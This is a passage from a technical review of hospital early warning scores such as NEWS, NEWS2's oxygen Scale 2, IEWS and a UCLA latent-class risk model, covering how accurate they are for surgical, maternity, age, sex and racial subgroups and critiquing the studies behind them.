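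A score's accuracy can depend as much on the hospital as on the patient's age. In the Yale comparison, Edelson and colleagues found that NEWS had its lowest AUROC, 0.784 (0.768–0.801), at the campus with the oldest patients (median age 73). The Epic index fell further there, to 0.727 (0.710–0.742) from 0.808 overall. But the AUROC for NEWS was almost as low, at 0.796, on a campus with a median age of 66. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results for the Epic index from 542,983 hospital stays and attributed 97% of the variation in AUROC to real differences between studies rather than chance.

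### Medical and surgical patients

Surgical patients are the clearest example of a group whose risk a score ranks as well as it ranks other patients' risk, but for whom it triggers alarms at a different rate. Kovacs, Jarvis and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of the National Early Warning Score*, studied 87,399 admissions in Portsmouth, including elective ones. The results cover only unplanned admissions because too few elective patients deteriorated for a useful comparison. The study defined an event as death, cardiac arrest or unanticipated intensive care within 24 hours.

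| | Medical | Surgical |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.874 (0.871–0.877) | 0.874 (0.868–0.880) |
| Observations at NEWS 5 or more | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Events caught at NEWS 5 or more | 70.2% | 60.6% |
| Events caught at NEWS 7 or more | 48.7% | 36.9% |

At a NEWS threshold of 5, staff would miss about 30% of events in medical patients and 39% in surgical patients, even though the AUROC was the same for both groups. Surgical patients had a higher risk than medical patients with the same NEWS. The extra risk came from unplanned intensive care, not from death or cardiac arrest.

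Lowering the threshold for surgical patients to 4 would catch 70.9% of events and flag 11.0% of observations, similar to a threshold of 5 for medical patients. Kovacs and colleagues thought it too early to recommend this. The surgical patients were 11 years younger on average, and the records did not show which of them had undergone an operation.

Scores also perform worse in surgical patients in American data. *Evaluating automated rules for rapid response system alarm triggers* (2017) applied published thresholds to 46,366 stays at two Midwestern academic hospitals. Every score had higher sensitivity and PPV in medical patients than in surgical patients. The most sensitive score, the Worthing system, had a sensitivity of 78% in medical patients and 68% in surgical patients. The score with the highest PPV had a PPV of 22% in medical patients and 18% in surgical patients.

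Different base rates could explain that gap in PPV. Medical patients had 5.86 events per 100 ward episodes and surgical patients had 3.93, a difference large enough to produce the gap even if the scores worked equally well in both groups. The gap in sensitivity needs another explanation, because sensitivity does not depend directly on the base rate.

The largest gap in how well a score ranks patients by risk comes from *Trustworthiness of a machine learning early warning model* (2025), where the AUROC was 0.869 across 35,937 medical admissions but only 0.677 across 25,214 surgical ones. The abstract gives no confidence intervals, but chance is an unlikely explanation with more than 7,000 adverse events. The score is probably the Deterioration Index, because *Novel machine learning model to improve performance* evaluated that index at four Mayo Clinic sites over the same dates.

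The score itself may not have been that much worse for surgical patients. Almost 20% of surgical admissions had an adverse event, compared with 6% of medical ones, whereas in the 2017 study the rate was higher for medical admissions. Adverse events included any transfer to intensive care. If some of these were planned transfers after major operations, vital signs would not have predicted the transfers, and no score could have ranked these patients correctly.

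The choice of outcome also makes the results for heart surgery harder to interpret. *Logistic early warning scores to predict death* found an AUROC of 0.75 for NEWS after cardiac surgery, whereas studies of acute medical patients typically report more than 0.85. But 86% of the events after cardiac surgery were returns to intensive care and only 4% were deaths. Death is easier for NEWS to predict, and its AUROC for death in Portsmouth was above 0.9 in both medical and surgical patients.

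Richer data may narrow the gap in accuracy between medical and surgical patients. In *Cardiorespiratory dynamics measured from continuous ECG monitoring improves detection of deterioration*, a model using only vital signs had an AUROC of 0.710 in non-cardiac medicine and 0.688 in non-cardiac surgery. Adding laboratory results and continuous heart monitoring raised these to 0.775 and 0.796. There were only 78 medical and 62 surgical events, so surgery's higher AUROC in the fuller model may be due to chance.

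### Maternity, cancer and transplant patients

Pregnancy changes the normal range of vital signs, which is why hospitals use separate charts for maternity patients. Arnolds, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection*, tested three obstetric and three general scores on 19,611 patients on Chicago maternity wards. The outcome was death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

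| Score | Designed for | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| eCART (an earlier version) | General wards | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) |
| Modified early obstetric warning system (MEOWS) | Maternity | 0.74 (0.72–0.76) |
| NEWS | General wards | 0.72 (0.70–0.75) |
| Maternal early warning criteria (MEWC) | Maternity | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| MEWS | General wards | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) |
| Maternal early warning trigger (MEWT) | Maternity | 0.65 (0.63–0.67) |

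The obstetric charts did not consistently rank patients better than NEWS. A general score not retrained for maternity patients outperformed them all, perhaps because it also used laboratory results.

Arnolds and colleagues concluded that the obstetric charts were more accurate than NEWS at particular thresholds, but the advantage is hard to judge. MEOWS had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 87%, compared with 43% and 92% for a NEWS of 4 or more, so it caught more cases but raised more false alarms. MEWT had a sensitivity of 31% at 98% specificity, close to the 34% for a NEWS of 5 or more at a similar specificity. The comparison may have put some obstetric charts at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to leave out signs that those charts count, such as a nurse's concern or a persistent headache in pre-eclampsia.

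All these figures are based on 43 women who deteriorated, three of whom died. The intervals are probably too narrow, because each woman contributed many observations. The low base rate also limits how often any score's alarms can be correct. If the MEOWS error rates applied once to each patient, only about one alarm in 100 would be correct.

There is less evidence for cancer patients. *Deep Learning-Based Early Warning Score for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* found that a cancer-specific score predicted deterioration better than MEWS and raised fewer false alarms. That does not show that MEWS works worse in cancer patients than in others, because the new score used changes in vital signs, which MEWS ignores and which might improve prediction for anyone. At the Yale campus with the highest proportion of cancer patients (21%), NEWS had an AUROC of 0.828, almost identical to its overall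 figure. This is only weak evidence that NEWS works as well in cancer patients, since that campus supplied 39% of all stays and the comparison did not separate cancer patients from the rest.

Studies tend to group transplant patients into larger categories. Kovacs and colleagues, for instance, counted renal transplant admissions as surgical. A good result for surgical patients as a whole is therefore weak evidence that a score works for transplant patients, a small group with a higher base rate.

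### Race and sex

In Byrd and colleagues' study of the eight Midwestern hospitals, the Deterioration Index did not generally perform worse for women or for Black patients. Its AUROC was at least as high in women as in men. In Black patients, its sensitivity was 1.21 times the value in White patients, and its PPV was 0.97 times the value in White patients. In Hispanic patients, its PPV was 1.35 times that in the comparison group, but only 24 Hispanic patients deteriorated.

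The index's worst result for a racial group was in American Indian and Alaska Native patients, for whom its sensitivity was 0.64 times that for White patients. This ratio is reported without an uncertainty interval and is based on only 33 deteriorations. For example, if the index caught 40% of deteriorating White patients, equal sensitivity would mean catching about 13 of the 33, and a ratio of 0.64 would mean catching about 8. Chance could plausibly account for a difference of five people. Byrd and colleagues also warn that unequal access to intensive care could produce such a gap even if the index were not at fault.

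Patients who did not disclose their ethnicity had a sensitivity ratio of 0.76. They were also the only group with a lower AUROC than the comparison group, at 0.93 times its value. This finding is based on more data, with 108 deteriorations, but it is unclear what these patients had in common.

Broad racial categories can also hide differences in how well scores perform. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) divided four broad groups into 26 finer ones, using 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department. They tested NEWS, a cardiac arrest score called CART and three models of their own. The outcomes were admission to hospital, a return visit within 72 hours, and a critical outcome, meaning either death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours.

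The team measured how much their own models' performance varied between the broad groups and within them. The variation within groups was larger in 9 of 12 combinations of outcome and measure. For all three outcomes, the models predicted less well for Brazilian patients, whom the records classed as White, than for White patients overall. NEWS and CART showed many of the same differences. The result held when the team shrank the broad groups to match the size of the finer ones, so small group size alone does not explain it.

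AUROC differed less consistently than error rates did, partly because error rates also varied with the base rates of the finer groups. Missed cases, the most serious kind of error, varied least. For the critical outcome, the team's model had missed-case rates that differed significantly only among the finer White groups, although false alarm rates differed within all four broad groups.

That does not rule out differences in missed cases between finer groups, because these groups contain few events. About 6% of all visits led to a critical outcome. At that rate, the 779 visits by Cuban patients would include about 47 critical outcomes, too few to detect anything but a large gap.

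## Scores that use named patient groups

The simplest way to correct a shared score is to use a named-group score, which scores patients differently according to groups chosen in advance. A hospital can give a group its own chart, as maternity wards do. It can also change the points for one measurement or, as Kovacs and colleagues considered for surgical patients, move the alarm threshold. NEWS2 already contains one such correction, for oxygen.

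### The second oxygen scale in NEWS2

Most patients with hypercapnic (type 2) respiratory failure have chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Under the original NEWS, patients with hypercapnic failure who were receiving oxygen scored 5 across most of their recommended saturation range of 88–92%. The Royal College of Physicians accepted that an urgent review might be reasonable the first time, but staff could not reset the chart once a doctor had confirmed that the saturation was right for that patient. Staff might also turn up the oxygen to lower the score, and too much oxygen can make these patients retain dangerous amounts of carbon dioxide.

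NEWS2 therefore has two scales for saturation. Scale 1 is the original one, and Scale 2 is for patients with hypercapnic failure.

| Oxygen saturation | Scale 1 | Scale 2, breathing air | Scale 2, receiving oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% or less | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 84–85% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 86–87% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 88–91% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 92% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 93% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 94% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 95% | 1 | 0 | 2 |
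| 96% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 97% or more | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both scales add 2 points for supplemental oxygen. For example, a man with COPD who has a saturation of 90% on oxygen and otherwise normal observations scores 5 on Scale 1 (3 + 2) and 2 on Scale 2 (0 + 2). If a nurse turns up the oxygen and his saturation reaches 97%, his score falls to 2 on Scale 1 but rises to 5 on Scale 2, which prompts an urgent review. If his saturation instead drops from 90% to 80%, his score rises by 3 points on Scale 2 but doesn't change on Scale 1.

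The college restricts Scale 2 to patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure confirmed by a blood gas test, during this admission or an earlier one. A competent clinical decision-maker must choose the scale and record the choice in the patient's notes. Staff then cross out the other scale on the chart.

Hospitals do not always follow these rules. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) acknowledged that staff often put COPD patients on Scale 2 without evidence of hypercapnia. Staff often did not document the decision, and the person who made it might not have been qualified to make it.

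The chart may contribute to the confusion. In the General Medical Council (2023) version, a qualified clinician must direct the use of Scale 2, but staff must also use that scale if the patient's target range is 88–92%. Doctors may set that target for anyone at risk of hypercapnia while they wait for blood gas results. Under the college's 2020 guidance, choosing a target and choosing a scale are separate decisions.

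### Fewer alarms, more missed deaths

The largest test of Scale 2, *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, used 251,266 admissions to hospitals in Oxford and Portsmouth. The researchers calculated NEWS and NEWS2 from the same stored observations and checked which observations were followed by death within 24 hours. They also applied Scale 2 to patients with no known risk of hypercapnic failure, to simulate its use by mistake. The table shows the results at a threshold of 5.

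| Patients | Deaths caught, NEWS | Deaths caught, NEWS2 with Scale 2 | False alarms, NEWS | False alarms, NEWS2 with Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented hypercapnic failure (1,394 admissions) | 90.7% | 80.9% | 42.2% | 31.2% |
| At risk of it (48,898) | 78.5% | 73.2% | 17.6% | 19.4% |
| Not at risk (202,094) | 72.0% | 73.5% | 6.4% | 12.6% |

"Deaths caught" is the share of observations before a death that scored 5 or more, and "false alarms" is the share of all other observations that scored 5 or more.

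In the patients it was designed for, Scale 2 cut false alarms by about a quarter, but the share of observations before a death that the score missed rose from 9% to 19%. A hospital could recover some of the lost sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but NEWS2 also ranked these patients slightly less well with Scale 2 (AUROC 0.841) than without it (0.862). In the at-risk group, which resembles the COPD patients whom staff put on Scale 2 without a blood gas result, Scale 2 missed more deaths and raised more false alarms.

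The study identified hypercapnic failure from oxygen prescriptions and the risk of it from diagnostic codes, and critics questioned whether the diagnoses were reliable. Tirkkonen, Karlsson and Skrifvars (2019) avoided that problem in *National early warning score (NEWS) and the new alternative SpO2 scale* by checking blood gas results. They studied 886 patients seen by a rapid response team in Tampere, Finland, 104 of whom had confirmed hypercapnic failure. Using Scale 2 for those 104 did not improve predictions of who would need intensive care or a new limit on treatment. The median score in the group was 9 on either scale. These patients were already sick enough for someone to call the team, so the result may not apply to a COPD patient having a routine check.

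Neither study tested the other purpose of Scale 2, which is to stop staff giving too much oxygen. In audits of COPD flare-ups, mortality was higher among patients given high-flow oxygen than among those given carefully adjusted oxygen. If Scale 2 prevents some of that harm, it could save lives while predicting death slightly less well. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two scales on the oxygen patients received and on their outcomes.

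### Different thresholds for every year of age

Scale 2 changes how one measurement is scored for one group, whereas the age-specific score that Shamout and colleagues built has separate thresholds for five vital signs at each year of age. They reasoned that normal vital signs change with age, while earlier scores were developed on patients with a median age above 60.

The team started with 2,538,099 sets of observations from 142,806 admissions to Oxford hospitals between July 2013 and July 2017. To set the thresholds for 30-year-olds, for example, they took the readings of all patients aged 25 to 35 and placed thresholds at chosen centiles for each vital sign. A pulse might score points if it was faster than 90% of those readings, and more points if it was faster than 99%. For 31-year-olds they used patients aged 26 to 36, and so on. They tried ranges from 1 to 10 years on either side of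 each age, and 5 years worked best.

An earlier Oxford score used the same centiles for every vital sign. Shamout and colleagues instead searched for the centiles that gave the highest AUROC at each age, partly by trial and error. They kept the NEWS points for consciousness and supplemental oxygen.

They validated the score on later emergency admissions in Oxford and on admissions in Portsmouth, which had supplied none of the development data.

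| | Oxford, NEWS | Oxford, age-specific | Portsmouth, NEWS | Portsmouth, age-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ages 16–45 | 0.763 | 0.820 | 0.836 | 0.840 |
| AUROC, ages 46 and over | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| Younger patients' observations to answer to catch 80% of events | 52.4% | 28.6% | 30.4% | 26.5% |

In Oxford, staff would have had to answer little more than half as many alarms for younger patients. In Portsmouth the gain almost disappeared, and NEWS did better in older patients. Shamout and colleagues suggest that their score may have fitted the Oxford data too closely. NEWS also had an advantage in Portsmouth, because its developers had used data from that hospital's medical assessment unit. Each score did best at the hospital that supplied its data, and the small gain for younger patients in Portsmouth is the better guide to what another hospital could expect.

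Centiles show how unusual a reading is for a patient's age, which helps if stable patients of different ages have different readings. But they do not account for how the base rate of death varies with age. A 25-year-old and an 85-year-old whose readings are equally unusual for their ages could get the same score, even though the older patient is much more likely to die.

### Adding points for age and sex

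The International Early Warning Score (IEWS) deals with the base rate directly by adding points for age and sex. In *Development and external validation of the International Early Warning Score*, Candel, Nissen and colleagues (2023) used 95,553 visits to three Dutch emergency departments to estimate how strongly each NEWS category, age and sex predicted death in hospital. They rounded the results to whole points. Men get 1 point. Patients get no points for age up to 40, after which the points rise to 4 at 66–75 and 7 at 91–100.

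Suppose three alert patients have the same readings: 22 breaths a minute, 95% saturation on air, a systolic pressure of 105, a pulse of 96 and a normal temperature.

| Patient | NEWS | IEWS points for vital signs | IEWS points for age and sex | IEWS total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Man, 70 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Man, 85 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 12 |

A hospital could not keep the NEWS thresholds for these totals, because an 85-year-old man with perfect vital signs would already score 7.

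The vital signs also have new weights. Reduced consciousness scores 5 instead of 3, oxygen treatment scores 1 instead of 2, and fever scores 0.

Candel and colleagues validated IEWS on 14,809 Danish emergency patients, where its AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.82 for NEWS. Some of that gain comes from easy comparisons between old and young patients, but ranking also improved within most age bands. The predicted risks were more accurate for the youngest and oldest patients. In the Dutch data, doctors who acted at a 5% risk of death would identify 15% more of the deaths with IEWS than with NEWS, without more false alarms. The gain in net benefit was similar in Denmark except among younger patients, very few of whom died.

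Candel and colleagues argue that the age-specific score should base points on how well a reading predicts the outcome, not on how common the reading is. They think this may explain the score's weaker results in older patients. But the two scores were designed for different tasks. IEWS predicts death at any time in the hospital stay from one set of observations on arrival, while the age-specific score predicts events within 24 hours from repeated observations on the ward.

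That difference matters for a ward alarm. Age did not help NEWS predict admission to intensive care in the Danish data, so extra points for age could call a critical care team to patients it cannot help. The Royal College of Physicians left age out of NEWS2 because it considered the relationship between age and the body's response to illness complex, and because age in years is not always a good guide to biological age.

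### Maternity and recent intensive care

NEWS2 excludes pregnant women, and hospitals use an entirely separate chart for them. This chart can include signs that matter only in this group, such as symptoms of pre-eclampsia, but the maternity charts in the Chicago comparison had no consistent advantage over NEWS.

Patients who have just left intensive care come with far more information than most. Pimentel, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Development of an enhanced scoring system to predict ICU readmission*, combined a risk estimate made on leaving intensive care with a measure of how abnormal the patient's later ward readings were:

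score = β × (1 − *t* ÷ *T*) × (risk on leaving intensive care) + (*t* ÷ *T*) × (abnormality of ward readings)

Here *t* is the time since the patient left intensive care, *T* is the longest time the score covers, and β sets the weight of the first estimate. That estimate uses 45 features of the intensive care stay, and its influence fades as the ward readings gain weight. One drawback is that abnormal ward readings barely affect the score in the first hours, when *t* is close to zero.

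In validation, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.724 for death or readmission to intensive care within 24 hours, compared with 0.653 for NEWS. The team had ward readings from only 273 patients in Oxford to develop the score and 136 in Reading to validate it. In Reading, 9.6% of all patients leaving intensive care later died in hospital or were readmitted. At that rate, only about 13 of the 136 would have had an event, so the size of the score's advantage over NEWS is very uncertain.

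### Letting staff adjust the score

Staff can also correct a score one patient at a time. The college's 2020 guidance lets clinicians set an individual alarm threshold after assessing a patient. It recommends reviewing that threshold daily for people with chronic respiratory failure who always score points for low oxygen.

Nurses also choose which alarms to act on. Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, studied 765 admissions to a respiratory service in Nottingham, all with at least one recorded task for possible deterioration. Outside office hours, a quarter of the patients' observations scored 5 or more, even though patients labelled as having chronic respiratory disease were scored on Scale 2. Only 6.5% of those high scores led to an urgent medical review, while 15% of the urgent reviews were for patients who scored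 below 5. Staff were more likely to ask for a review if a patient's need for oxygen was rising, an increase that NEWS2 does not measure.

Danish researchers built this kind of judgement into the score. Herlev Hospital's trial registration, *Individual Early Warning Score (I-EWS)*, describes a system in which a nurse sees the usual NEWS total and can add up to 6 points or subtract up to 4. The adjusted total determines the response. A nurse could, for instance, raise a grey, sweating patient's score from 2 to 7, triggering an emergency assessment, or lower the score of a patient with long-standing lung disease from 5 to 1.

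In *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score* (2022), Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues tested I-EWS at eight hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Four randomly chosen hospitals used it first, then swapped with the other four after six and a half months. The researchers aimed to show that I-EWS saved work without raising the 30-day death rate by more than 0.5 percentage points.

| | I-EWS | NEWS |
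|---|---|---|
| Patients | 46,470 | 44,494 |
| Died within 30 days | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Scores recorded per patient per day | 3.10 | 3.14 |

Estimated mortality was 0.22 percentage points higher with I-EWS (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.48). I-EWS therefore met the trial's safety criterion, but only narrowly, because the result is compatible with almost five extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Nurses using I-EWS recorded one fewer score for every 25 days of patient care, which would not justify the extra deaths if they are real. The NEWS hospitals already had a local system for overriding the score, which may have made the two arms more alike.

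Surgical patients had higher mortality with I-EWS, and Nielsen and colleagues advise caution in using the score for this group. Mortality was also higher in the hospitals that used I-EWS in autumn and winter, which the researchers attribute mainly to the season.

Nurses' judgement may still contain useful information. *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale with the National Early Warning* (2024) found that adding a rating of nurses' intuition to NEWS gave more net benefit in predicting serious adverse events among patients on medical, surgical and geriatric wards. That study measured prediction, while the Danish trial measured what happened when nurses could use their judgement to change the score.

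### Clear rules, imperfect labels

A major advantage of named groups is that anyone can inspect the rules. A doctor can see in the IEWS points table that a patient breathing six times a minute gets 0 points for respiratory rate, whereas NEWS gives 3, and can object before a hospital adopts the score. A hospital can also easily audit Scale 2 by comparing the list of patients on it with their blood gas results.

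But the rules work only if patients are labelled correctly. A patient with pneumonia and a saturation of 89% on air scores 3 on Scale 1, but 0 if someone wrongly puts her on Scale 2. Once she is on oxygen with a saturation of 97%, the same mistake adds 3 points to her score. In the Oxford and Portsmouth simulation, using Scale 2 by mistake roughly doubled the false alarms. It also raised overall sensitivity slightly, which could easily have hidden missed cases among patients breathing air.

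Patients can also belong to several groups at once. An 84-year-old woman with hypercapnic failure, for example, might leave intensive care after bowel surgery. Scale 2, IEWS and the post-intensive-care score each cover part of her situation, but they were not designed to work together, and adding up their corrections could count the same risk twice. Fitting separate scores to every combination soon leaves too little data for each score. Of the 1,394 admissions with documented hypercapnic failure, 229 were surgical. If their mortality matched that of the whole group, only about 26 deaths would be available for setting the points.

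Patients who are correctly given the same label can still differ greatly. In 77% of the admissions with documented hypercapnic failure, the patient had at least one saturation reading above 92% while breathing air. If a patient's saturation is usually 95%, a fall to 89% may be the start of a serious illness, but both readings score 0 on Scale 2.

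## Scores that infer hidden patient classes

Some patients need different scores but belong to groups that their records don't label. Statisticians call these groups hidden, or latent, classes. To build a latent-class score, a computer searches past records for groups of patients whose measurements follow similar patterns. A new patient's readings then count differently toward the score depending on which groups the patient probably belongs to.

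Nurses do not have to pick the right chart, and a patient who fits several descriptions can belong partly to several classes. However, a class may have no obvious meaning, so a doctor cannot easily check whether a patient is in the right one.

Alaa and colleagues criticised the Rothman Index for fitting only the average patient. They built a detailed example from records at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

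### Treating measurements as curves

The UCLA model treats each vital sign and blood test as a continuous curve that staff sample every one to four hours. It describes these curves with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. A Gaussian process needs an average level and a rule for how closely readings taken at different times should agree. The UCLA rule is

correlation = exp[−(*t* − *t*′)² ÷ 2ℓ²]

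Here *t* and *t*′ are the times of two readings, and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the curve can change. If ℓ is 4 hours, readings one hour apart have a correlation of 0.97, readings 4 hours apart 0.61 and readings 12 hours apart 0.01. A rise in pulse from 70 to 110 is therefore very surprising within an hour, but not overnight.

A computer can use these components to calculate the probability of any set of readings, even if they were taken at irregular intervals. The model also accounts for measurements that tend to change together. If a falling blood pressure usually comes with a rising pulse, the two signs together are weaker evidence than two unrelated signs would be. Alaa and colleagues argue that the Rothman Index ignores this and so counts some risks twice. Their own model also simplifies, by using one length scale for every measurement, as if temperature could change as fast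 as pulse.

A stable patient's curves keep the same average throughout the stay. Because a deteriorating patient's averages change, the model divides that patient's stay into equal periods called epochs, each with its own averages and correlations. The researchers counted the epochs backwards from the transfer to intensive care to line up patients whose stays differed in length.

### How the computer finds the classes

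Training starts with stable patients, meaning those who went home. They make up more than 90% of the records, and their steady curves need fewer parameters. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation starts with a guess at each class's typical curves. It calculates the probability that each patient belongs to each class, then refits each class's curves, weighting each patient by their probability of belonging to that class. It repeats these two steps until the probabilities barely change.

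More classes always fit past data better, so the team needed a rule for when to stop adding them. It used the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for complexity:

criterion = log-likelihood − ½ × (number of parameters) × ln(number of stable patients)

The log-likelihood measures how probable the observed readings are under the model. The team's screening kept ten measurements, which gives each class 66 parameters: 10 for averages, 55 for variation and correlation, and one for the length scale. With about 4,700 stable patients in training, an extra class must raise the log-likelihood by about 280 to be worth adding. The algorithm selected six classes. Surprisingly, the screening had dropped breathing rate, the most influential input in eCARTv5.

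A new patient has few readings, so the model estimates class membership from information available at admission, using a linear regression that links this information to the class probabilities from the earlier step. A stem cell transplant had the largest coefficient (0.109), followed by the hospital floor (0.096), sex (0.083) and transfer from elsewhere (0.083). Age had the smallest (0.011), but this ranking may be misleading because coefficients depend on units. If the team measured age in years, a 50-year difference would shift a class weight by 0.55, about five times as much as a transplant.

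Finally, the algorithm assigns deteriorating patients to the existing six classes by random draws, using the probabilities from the regression, and fits each class's deterioration curves to the patients drawn for it. It does not search for new classes among these patients because the training data included only about 430 of them. Each class therefore has about 70 deteriorating patients on average.

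### One risk from several experts

Each class now has an "expert", a pair of fitted models for stable and deteriorating patients. The expert applies Bayes' rule to the readings so far, comparing how probable they are under the two models. Nobody knows which epoch a new patient is in, so the calculation averages over the possibilities. The final score combines the experts' answers:

R(t, y) = sum over z of β_z(y) × R_z(t)

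Here R_z(t) is the risk at time *t* according to the expert for class *z*, and β_z(y) is the weight that the patient's admission data, *y*, give to that class.

Suppose there are two classes, and a patient's admission data give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The expert models for those classes estimate her risk at 0.10 and 0.45, so her score is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.205. Another patient has the same readings, but his admission data give the reverse weights, so he scores 0.345. An alarm threshold of 0.25 would alert staff to him but not to her.

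*Personalized Risk Scoring for Critical Care Patients* (Alaa, Yoon and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, shows this effect with real readings. The team recalculated a woman's risk from the same vital signs, but as if she were a man transferred from another hospital. The risk rose because the new admission data gave more weight to an expert with higher risk estimates.

That version also compared blending with a simpler rule that chose the expert based only on whether the patient had a stem cell transplant. Under such a rule, the first patient above would score 0.10 if she were placed in the lower-risk class, and her 30% chance of belonging to the other class would be ignored. Blending predicted better, but it used seven admission features while the simpler rule used one, so the extra information may explain some of its advantage.

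### The test at UCLA

Alaa and colleagues used records of 6,321 patients on UCLA's general medicine service, admitted from 2013 to 2016. They trained the model on 5,130 patients and tested it on the 1,191 most recent. The outcome was transfer to intensive care, which 8.3% of patients needed. The model's AUROC was 0.806, compared with 0.72 for the Rothman Index.

The table shows the number of false alarms per true alarm. For comparison, the team trained two standard methods, logistic regression and random forest, which averages many decision trees.

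| Sensitivity | Six-class model | Logistic regression | Random forest | Rothman Index | MEWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.76 | 2.30 | 3.31 | 3.98 | 5.90 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 3.95 | 4.62 | 4.56 | 7.13 |
| 60% | 2.44 | 4.99 | 5.45 | 5.62 | 7.06 |
| 70% | 3.15 | 6.25 | 6.41 | 6.35 | 8.80 |
| 80% | 4.81 | 7.20 | 6.94 | 7.33 | 9.31 |

At 50% sensitivity, the six-class model had a PPV of 32%, compared with 18% for the Rothman Index, so it raised fewer than half as many false alarms.

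These results rest on few events, since only about 96 of the dataset's 524 transfers were in the test set. By a standard approximation, the AUROC of 0.806 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.86. The advantage over the Rothman Index is unlikely to be due to chance (the reported p-value is below 0.01), but its size is uncertain.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the Rothman Index, which combines 26 variables, including heart rhythms and nursing assessments. The UCLA data consisted of 21 vital signs and laboratory tests, so if the team calculated the index from those alone, it tested an incomplete version. The earlier paper, which used only five vital signs, gives some support to this suspicion. The index did worse than MEWS in that paper, but clearly better on nearly the same patients when 21 measurements were available.

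An AUROC from this test is not comparable with those from the Yale study. At UCLA, an alarm counted as correct if it came at any time before the transfer, and some patients stayed for more than 100 days. The Yale researchers counted only events within the next 24 hours.

The paper's printed formula for PPV is wrong because it omits the base rate. It divides sensitivity by the sum of sensitivity and the share of stable patients flagged. By that formula, 2.16 false alarms per true alarm at 50% sensitivity would mean flagging 108% of stable patients, which is impossible. With the base rate included, the figure is about 9%, which is plausible, so the mistake is probably in the formula and not in the results.

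A more serious gap is that the paper reports no results by age, sex, race or hidden class, and doesn't give the size or base rate of each class. The model could have made predictions much better for transplant patients and slightly worse for everyone else, and the overall figures would still look good.

### How much the classes add

The six-class model differs from the Rothman Index in many ways besides its classes. For example, it uses the patient's whole history, while the index uses only the latest readings. To isolate the effect of personalisation, Alaa and colleagues also ran their model with a single class. On average, the single-class model raised alarms 5 hours before physicians decided to transfer the patient, compared with 12 hours for the six-class model.

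Using six classes instead of one also gave a 10% higher PPV at 60% sensitivity, but it is unclear whether "10%" means percentage points or a relative gain. At that sensitivity, the six-class model's PPV was 30% and the Rothman Index's was 15%. If the gain was 10 percentage points, the one-class model's PPV was 20%, and the classes account for two-thirds of the improvement over the index. If the gain was relative, the one-class model's PPV was about 27%, and the classes account for less than a fifth of the improvement.

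Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of hidden classes, because the one-class version could not use admission data, which enter the model only through the class weights. Some of the gain may come from including stem cell transplant status rather than from dividing patients into classes. A fairer comparison would have used a shared model that took transplant status, age and the other admission data as ordinary inputs.

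### Assumptions that conflict

The model depends on two independence assumptions. First, if the hospital already knows a patient's admission data, knowing her class does not help predict whether she will deteriorate. Second, if it already knows her class, the admission data does not help predict this.

Together they imply that if a patient could belong to either of two classes, both classes must have the same base rate of deterioration. If her class adds no information about her risk beyond her admission data, her chance of deteriorating is the same in both classes. If her admission data add no information beyond her class, that chance is the base rate of her class. But the model gives each class its own base rate, and Alaa and colleagues stress that transplant patients are at higher risk.

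The conflict matters when the algorithm assigns deteriorating patients to classes. Suppose that 5% of patients deteriorate in one class and 15% in the other, and that 1,000 patients each have a 70% chance of belonging to the lower-risk class, based on their admission data. Of the 700 in that class, 35 deteriorate, as do 45 of the 300 in the other. More than half of the 80 deteriorating patients therefore belong to the higher-risk class, but the algorithm would assign only 30% of them to it. Most of the patients it used to fit the lower-risk class's deterioration curves would belong to the other class.

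The scoring method also simplifies the class weights by basing them only on admission data, so they never change as readings arrive. But readings contain information about class, which is how the algorithm found the classes. In the earlier example, suppose the patient's readings are four times as probable in the higher-risk class as in the lower-risk one. Bayes' rule would change her weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.37 and 0.63, and raise her risk from 0.205 to 0.32.

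The model evidently ranked patients well despite these problems. They could worsen its calibration more than its ranking, but the team did not report calibration.

Another weakness is that the algorithm finds its classes without using patient outcomes. A new class has to describe stable patients' readings better, but it may capture a difference that has no bearing on who will deteriorate. Some classes may also help predict deterioration. For example, stable men at UCLA had an average systolic pressure of 138 mmHg and stable women 130 mmHg, so the same reading could reasonably mean different things for men and women.

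### Later models from the same hospital

The UCLA group soon tried other kinds of hidden structure. *A Semi-Markov Switching Linear Gaussian Model for Censored Physiological Data* (Alaa, Yoon and colleagues, 2016) models a patient's condition as a hidden state that can change during the stay. The state describes how the patient is doing (stable, intermediate or deteriorating), rather than what kind of patient they are, as a class does. A patient who leaves the intermediate state has a 94% chance of becoming stable and a 6% chance of deteriorating. The method still uses admission data to weight several versions of the model.

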